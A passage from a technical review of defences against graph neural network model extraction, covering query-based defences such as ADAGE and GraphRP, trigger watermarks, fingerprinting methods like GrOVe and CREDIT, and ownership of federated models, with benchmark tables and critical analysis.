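The first five defences barely hinder extraction. Returning only labels has almost no effect because an attacker can train a surrogate on labels alone. Rounding does slightly more, but it can hide the right answer from honest users. If probabilities are rounded to the nearest of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, then 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 become ⅓, ⅓ and 0, and the user can't tell which of the first two classes has the higher probability.

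PRADA and adaptive misinformation reduce fidelity much more, but on Cora they also roughly halve the accuracy for honest users. Adaptive misinformation lowers accuracy on other graphs too, by about 8 points on AmazonRatings and 44 on Photo.

Even the fidelity figures for PRADA may overstate the protection. The next table compares them with the share of marker nodes (a set of test nodes) that still received the model's original label.

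| Graph | Honest users' accuracy | Original labels kept | Median fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 40.2% | 43.0% | 41.9% |
| Computer science co-authors | 75.0% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Physics co-authors | 83.4% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| RomanEmpire | 19.7% | 25.4% | 24.6% |
| CiteSeer | 69.3% | 100% | 33.5% |
| PubMed | 78.0% | 100% | 59.7% |

On the first four graphs, the surrogates agreed with the defended service about as often as the service agreed with the original model. We would expect this if the attacker had copied the original model well and the comparison used answers that PRADA had altered. A perfect copy of the original Cora model would then agree with the service only 43% of the time. An attacker can still make a good copy when most answers are wrong. If 43% of the answers are right and the rest are spread evenly over six other classes, each wrong class gets less than 10% of the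 answers, so the right label is still the most common one among similar nodes.

On CiteSeer and PubMed, PRADA lowered the surrogates' fidelity without changing honest users' labels. But here too, a comparison with the undefended model is needed to show whether the surrogates were really worse.

### ADAGE: penalising customers who explore the whole graph

Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *ADAGE*, base their defence on how much of the model's territory a customer explores. An attacker who wants a complete copy has to ask about many kinds of node, whereas they expect an honest customer to stay within a small part of the graph. The defence works as follows:

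1. Before deployment, the owner divides the training graph into communities, groups of nodes with many links among themselves, and calculates each community's average embedding.
2. For each query, the service calculates the node's embedding and finds the community with the nearest average.
3. The service adds that community to the customer's record and calculates τ, the share of all communities the customer has reached so far.
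4. With probability ρ, the service swaps the highest probability in its answer with that of a randomly chosen class.

The swap probability is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\eta(1 - 2\tau)}}$$

With η = 10, the value used in the experiments, ρ is 0.2% for a customer who has reached 20% of the communities, 12% at 40%, 50% at 50% and 88% at 60%. If the service returns embeddings instead of probabilities, it adds random noise that grows similarly with coverage. On the ACM graph, where nodes are research papers in three classes, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.001 at 20% coverage and 1 at 40%.

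The table shows results on ACM when the service returns probabilities. The attacker sends 226 queries, and the honest customer asks about a single community.

| Model | Surrogate accuracy, no defence | Surrogate accuracy, ADAGE | Honest customer, no defence | Honest customer, ADAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 88.5% | 36.9% | 89.9% | 88.7% |
| GIN | 85.5% | 30.5% | 87.3% | 84.2% |
| GraphSAGE | 88.1% | 31.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
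| Graph Transformer | 88.3% | 32.3% | 96.2% | 94.4% |

The GAT target was 90.0% accurate on the test nodes, so its surrogate's fidelity with ADAGE can be at most 47%. Unlike ADAGE, fixed noise could not stop the attacker without making the model much less accurate for honest customers. Noise weak enough for honest customers left the GAT surrogate at 87.5%, and increasing it enough to stop the attacker reduced an honest customer's accuracy to 37.0%.

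Surrogate accuracy drops further than the formula seems to allow. Xu and colleagues divided ACM into 300 communities, so 226 queries can reach at most 75% of them. Even if every query reached a new community, the service would swap only about 75 of the 226 answers, nearly all of them late in the sequence. An attacker could train on the earlier answers and discard the rest. Accuracy near 33%, about what random guessing among three classes would give, would make more sense if they applied the final swap probability to all 226 answers. A real service cannot do this because it has already sent the earlier ones.

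The assumption about honest customers is also questionable. Xu and colleagues tested customers who asked about one to five communities, and acknowledge that customers with broader interests would receive worse answers. For example, a bank that screens all its payments would look just like an attacker to the defence.

They also tested attackers who know about the defence. Repeating each query up to 200 times and averaging the answers hardly helped. With 2,000 repetitions, the surrogate's accuracy was only about 14% below the undefended level when the service returned embeddings. The owner can prevent this averaging attack by always adding the same noise to the same query. An attacker who knew the communities and chose most queries from the same one reached 55.2% accuracy, compared with 87.3% without the defence.

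Using several accounts is a more serious problem. If an attacker opens five accounts and uses each to reach a different fifth of the communities, no account has a swap probability above 0.2%, so the attacker gets almost clean answers for the whole graph. For services that return embeddings, Xu and colleagues transform the embeddings differently for each account, so the attacker must first work out how to combine them. With two accounts, this took about 162 times as much computing as training a model from scratch. This protection does not work for labels, which mean the same thing on every account. For these, Xu and colleagues suggest identity checks, or making customers do more computing for queries that reveal more.

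### Reprogramming the model to mislead unfamiliar queries

Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, propose a defence called GraphRP that keeps no record of past queries. It protects models that classify whole graphs. Model reprogramming normally adapts a trained model to a new task by adding a small learned change while leaving the original weights alone. Here the new task is to give misleading answers to suspicious queries:

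1. The owner summarises the structure of each private training graph using its nodes' numbers of links, how often their neighbours are linked to each other, and numbers called eigenvalues that describe the graph's overall shape.
2. The owner groups these summaries into clusters and stores the centre of each cluster as a prototype of a normal graph.
3. The service summarises each incoming graph in the same way and measures its squared distance *d* from the nearest prototype.
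4. The service converts the distance into a gate α between 0 and 1, then adds α times a learned disturbance to the node representations in every layer.

The gate is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(d - t)}}$$

where *t* is a learned threshold and γ controls how sharply the gate opens. With γ = 10 and *t* = 0.5, a familiar graph at *d* = 0.1 gets α ≈ 0.02, so its answer hardly changes. An unfamiliar graph at *d* = 0.9 gets α ≈ 0.98 and receives almost the full disturbance.

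The owner learns the disturbance from private graphs and a separate set of unfamiliar graphs. Training rewards correct answers on the private graphs and answers on the unfamiliar graphs that differ from the original model's by at least a chosen margin.

The table shows the accuracy of three surrogate designs when the service returns probabilities, and the target model's accuracy for honest users. GIUNET and GIC are two other designs for classifying graphs. Each cell gives the accuracy without the defence, then with it.

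| Dataset | GraphSAGE surrogate | GIUNET surrogate | GIC surrogate | Honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 76.5% → 60.3% | 93.4% → 78.2% | 90.4% → 75.0% | 94.5% → 93.2% |
| ENZYMES | 56.1% → 36.4% | 68.5% → 57.5% | 60.9% → 54.5% | 66.3% → 64.7% |
| NCI1 | 63.5% → 52.1% | 78.7% → 65.6% | 82.0% → 68.2% | 84.5% → 81.6% |

GraphRP lowered surrogate accuracy more than the five other defences in the comparison, which included adaptive misinformation. Wen and colleagues report that honest users lose less than 2% in accuracy, but on NCI1 they lose about three points. The attacker's choice of surrogate architecture also matters a lot. On MUTAG, the GIUNET surrogate was still 78.2% accurate with the defence in place, better than the GraphSAGE surrogate without it. Wen and colleagues do not report fidelity, but the accuracies imply that on MUTAG, with the defence in place, it was at most about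 67% for GraphSAGE and 85% for GIUNET.

GraphRP depends on attack queries looking different from the private data. When Wen and colleagues tested an attacker who generated graphs with realistic structure, the GraphSAGE surrogate's accuracy on MUTAG rose only from 60.3% to 61.5%. It reached 63.6% when private graphs made up 10% of the queries. They did not test a competitor whose whole query set resembles the owner's data, such as a rival drug company with similar molecules. Such queries would mostly not open the gate that triggers misleading answers. An honest chemist who asks about an unusual new molecule could open it and be misled.

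Wen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much worse the surrogate must be than the target. The bound subtracts a term that grows with the difference between the attacker's graphs and the private ones. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the defence is most active, because the gate opens only when that difference is large.

ADAGE penalises variety in a customer's queries, even when each one looks ordinary, while GraphRP penalises unfamiliar graphs, even if a customer sends only one. An owner could use both, but honest customers would then face wrongful penalties from both.

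### Watermarks and what happens to them on copies

If an attacker succeeds in copying a model, the owner may want to prove it. A trigger-based watermark is a secret habit that the owner trains into the model:

1. The owner creates secret inputs, called triggers, and assigns each a label that an ordinary model would be unlikely to give.
2. The owner trains the model on the triggers along with the normal data.
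3. When a suspicious model appears, the owner queries it with the triggers and counts how many of the secret labels it returns.

The four watermarks in GraphIP-Bench differ mainly in their triggers. RandomWM uses a random graph with random features and labels. BackdoorWM overwrites some features of real nodes, in one setup changing 20 features to 0.99. SurviveWM adds a training term that pulls the triggers' representations towards those of ordinary data, so that a copied model will inherit them. ImperceptibleWM uses triggers that are hard to tell from normal inputs.

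The next table shows the results on Computers at a budget of 0.25.

| Watermark | Secret labels returned by the protected model | Secret labels returned by the copies | Median fidelity of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 100% | 59.2% | 71.1% |
| RandomWM | 100% | 14.7% | 85.3% |
| SurviveWM | 100% | 10.0% | 74.6% |
| ImperceptibleWM | 100% | 0.0% | 84.3% |

The Computers graph has ten classes, so a model that guessed evenly would return about 10% of the secret labels. SurviveWM's result is therefore no better than chance. Its results on other graphs were also close to chance for almost every attack: the copies returned about 34% of the secret labels on PubMed (three classes), 20% on AmazonRatings (five) and 5.5% on RomanEmpire (18).

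BackdoorWM did better, but how well its watermark survived in the copies varied widely between datasets. On AmazonRatings, most copies returned more than 65% of the secret labels, while on RomanEmpire most returned less than 10%. The watermark did not reliably transfer better when the attacker sent more queries or received full probabilities. On RomanEmpire, the share of secret labels returned stayed between 0% and 5.9% across nine combinations of query budget and answer type.

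Zhao and colleagues also repeated two of the original studies to check that their setup had not caused these failures. On MSRC-9, a dataset from the SurviveWM study, protected models returned 88.2% of the secret labels, but the median copy returned 5.9%. For BackdoorWM, they trained a student of the same design on the target's softened probabilities, as in the original study. The median student returned 100% of the secret labels on PubMed and 70% on Computers, but none on CiteSeer or RomanEmpire.

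Watermarks usually reduce accuracy modestly, with a median loss of between 0.1 and 3.9 points across the seven graphs with high homophily. BackdoorWM typically took about two seconds to apply, and ImperceptibleWM took about 11 minutes. Watermarks do not make a model harder to copy, so their usefulness depends on whether copies inherit them.

### Why ordinary queries can miss a secret trigger

An attacker can lose a watermark without finding or removing it. Suppose the trigger is a feature that is zero for every ordinary node, and a simple model scores each class with a weighted sum of the features. The owner trains on trigger nodes, so the weight linking this feature to the secret label might grow to 8.

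In the attacker's queries, the feature is zero for each node and its neighbours, so the weight of 8 does not affect the target's answers, even through message passing. The surrogate's corresponding weight does not change during training, because each update is proportional to the feature's value. The surrogate can therefore agree with the target on every ordinary node but respond to the trigger according to its random starting weights.

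A mark can transfer if the attacker's queries resemble the triggers. On MSRC-9, copies made with data-free attacks returned 41% to 47% of SurviveWM's secret labels, compared with at most 15% for copies made with real graphs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that artificial queries fall in the same unusual region as the triggers. Triggers close to ordinary data are more likely to transfer, but also more likely to change the answers honest users receive.

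### False accusations and independent lookalikes

An unrelated model can return some of the secret labels by chance. Suppose the owner has ten triggers with labels chosen independently from ten classes. If an unrelated model has a 10% chance of matching each one, the probability that it matches at least six is about 1 in 7,000, so even a 60% match would be strong evidence of copying. With a single trigger, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in ten.

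Some watermarks in GraphIP-Bench seem to be this small. On Cora, BackdoorWM's result was 0% or 100% in every run, as if it had only one trigger node. The calculation also fails if all triggers share one label, because an unrelated model that gives this label to any unusual input would match them all. Owners should therefore test their triggers on many independently trained models.

An owner could also cheat by finding a few odd answers in a competitor's model and claiming that those inputs were secret triggers all along. Owners could rule this out by depositing their triggers and labels with a third party before releasing their own models.

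Fingerprinting leaves the model unchanged. The owner records an existing feature of the model's behaviour and checks whether the suspect model shares it. The risk of mistaking an independently trained model for a copy is greater here, because models trained for the same task often behave alike. The shadow-graph surrogate, for example, reached 79% fidelity on Cora.

GraphIP-Bench includes a fingerprint based on the model's answers to selected queries. Copies matched 48.0% of it on Computers and 51.0% on Photo. Without match rates for independent models, we cannot tell whether these matches are evidence of copying.

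GrOVe, a method from 2023, compares embeddings instead of predictions. The owner runs the same nodes through their own model and the suspect model, then uses a classifier to judge whether the embeddings are similar enough to indicate copying. GNNFingers does not need the suspect's embeddings, because it constructs special input graphs and trains a verifier on the predictions that known copies and unrelated models make for them. Methods of this kind require the owner to train many example models.

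When Zhao and colleagues ran GrOVe on extracted surrogates, it identified 74.0% of the copies and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the independent models. This is much better than most of the watermarks, but the chance that a flagged model is a copy still depends on how the owner chooses which models to test. If an owner tests 1,000 models of which five are copies, GrOVe would flag about four copies and four independent models. If the owner tests only models that other evidence makes as likely as not to be copies, more than 99% of the flagged models would be copies.

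### CREDIT and its certified test

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, aim to put a mathematical limit on both false accusations and missed copies. They measure similarity by mutual information, which is how much knowing one model's embeddings reduces uncertainty about the other's. The procedure has four steps:

1. The owner adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the embeddings that the protected model returns.
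2. The owner calculates β, an upper limit on the mutual information between these noisy embeddings and those of any other model.
3. The owner sets a threshold *T* between 0 and β.
4. The owner runs a set of verification inputs through both models, estimates the mutual information and calls the suspect a copy if the estimate exceeds *T*.

The limit and the threshold are

$$\beta = \frac{n\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad T = \beta\left[1 - r\, e^{-Q\beta/(k d m)}\right]$$

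Here *n* is the number of inputs, Δ is the largest possible distance between two embeddings of neighbouring inputs, *Q* is the attacker's query budget, *d* is the length of an embedding and *m* is the number of verification inputs. The constants *r* and *k* lie between 0 and 1. The threshold rises with *Q* because an attacker with more queries should produce a closer copy.

Suppose β = 2, *d* = 10, *m* = 100 and *r* = *k* = 0.5. With 100 queries, the threshold is about 1.33. With 1,000 queries, it is about 1.98, so the owner can detect a copy only if it comes within 1% of the theoretical maximum.

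The certificate limits errors in estimating the mutual information. If a copy's true mutual information exceeds the threshold by *g*, the probability of missing the copy is at most $e^{-2mg^2/C^2}$, where *C* measures how much one input can change the estimate. With *m* = 1,000 and *C* = 1, this bound is about two in a billion if *g* = 0.1, but 82% if *g* = 0.01. The certificate does not prove that a real copy's true mutual information will exceed the threshold, and it protects an independent model only if that model's true mutual information is below the threshold.

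Independent models need not have low mutual information with the protected model, although Shen and colleagues argue that they usually do. Both models process the same inputs, so their embeddings can depend strongly on each other even if neither model was copied. A "model" that returned its input unchanged would have the highest possible mutual information with the protected embeddings, because apart from the noise, those embeddings depend only on the input. The theory therefore cannot guarantee that independent models score lower than copies, and the method relies on their doing so in practice.

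In experiments on CIFAR-10 images, CREDIT separated copies from independent models perfectly, with an AUC of 1. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to graph classifiers, the AUC was 0.78 on ENZYMES and 0.75 on PROTEINS. At 0.75, a randomly chosen independent model looks more like a copy than a randomly chosen real copy does about one time in four, which is too often for CREDIT alone to support an accusation.

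The noise had little effect on accuracy for honest users. For GCNs, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 40.6% on ENZYMES and rose slightly on PROTEINS. With more noise, the owner is less likely to miss a copy but more likely to make a false accusation. GrOVe and CREDIT also need the suspect model's embeddings, which a thief who offers only labels would not reveal voluntarily.

### Who owns a federated model

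Suppose ten hospitals train a GNN together. Each provides data and computing power, and each ends up with a full copy of the model that it could pass on. Defences that alter the model's answers to queries can't prevent this.

Those defences are also harder to use against outsiders. ADAGE needs the communities of the whole training graph, but each hospital knows only its own part. To detect an attacker who spreads queries among the hospitals' services, the hospitals would also have to share records of who sent which queries, and those records may be sensitive.

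A watermark common to all ten copies could show that a leaked model came from the federation, but not which hospital leaked it. To trace the leak, the server could put a different mark in each hospital's copy. However, a malicious server can also get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients. A federation that requires clients to check that their models match would have to make an exception for the marks or add them only after training.

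The hospitals also need to agree on who may add a watermark. One hospital could train its own triggers into the shared model and later claim to be the sole owner. Training in triggers is technically the same as a backdoor attack, so a server that filters out suspicious updates might remove a legitimate watermark. With secure aggregation, the server cannot see which hospital added a watermark. If several hospitals add them, each can show that it took part but not that it owns the whole model.

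Anyone who knows a watermark's triggers can test a suspect model for it, but can also train the watermark out of a leaked copy. If all ten hospitals know the triggers, the leaker does too, but if only the server knows them, the hospitals have to trust its accusations. A neutral third party could hold the triggers and run the test. Fingerprints don't solve the problem, because every hospital can calculate them from its own copy and make the same claim.

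*FedGMark* (2024) proposes a watermark for federated graph learning. Each client uses the structure of its own graphs to learn triggers suited to them, then trains on the marked graphs. After training, a verifier combines all the clients' marks into a global one, adds it to test graphs and checks whether the suspect model gives the expected answers. In the same study, marks based on random graphs did not reach high accuracy even on the federated model, and three kinds of removal attack weakened them further. A combined mark suits joint ownership because it represents every client, but it does not by itself identify a client that leaks the model.

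Other methods address ownership of federated models in general. *Watermarking Graph Neural Networks via Explanations for Ownership Protection* (2025) cites two, FedIPR and FedTracker. FedTracker aims to verify ownership and trace a leaked copy to its source.

There is much less evidence for federated GNNs than for GNNs with a single owner. GraphIP-Bench's watermark results, which show how easily a watermark disappears during extraction, come from centrally trained models, as do the main results for ADAGE, GraphRP and CREDIT. A direct test would train a watermarked GNN across several clients, extract it using only its outputs, and compare the extracted copies with independently trained federated models. It should also include a client that leaks its own copy of the model, since that client would need no queries.
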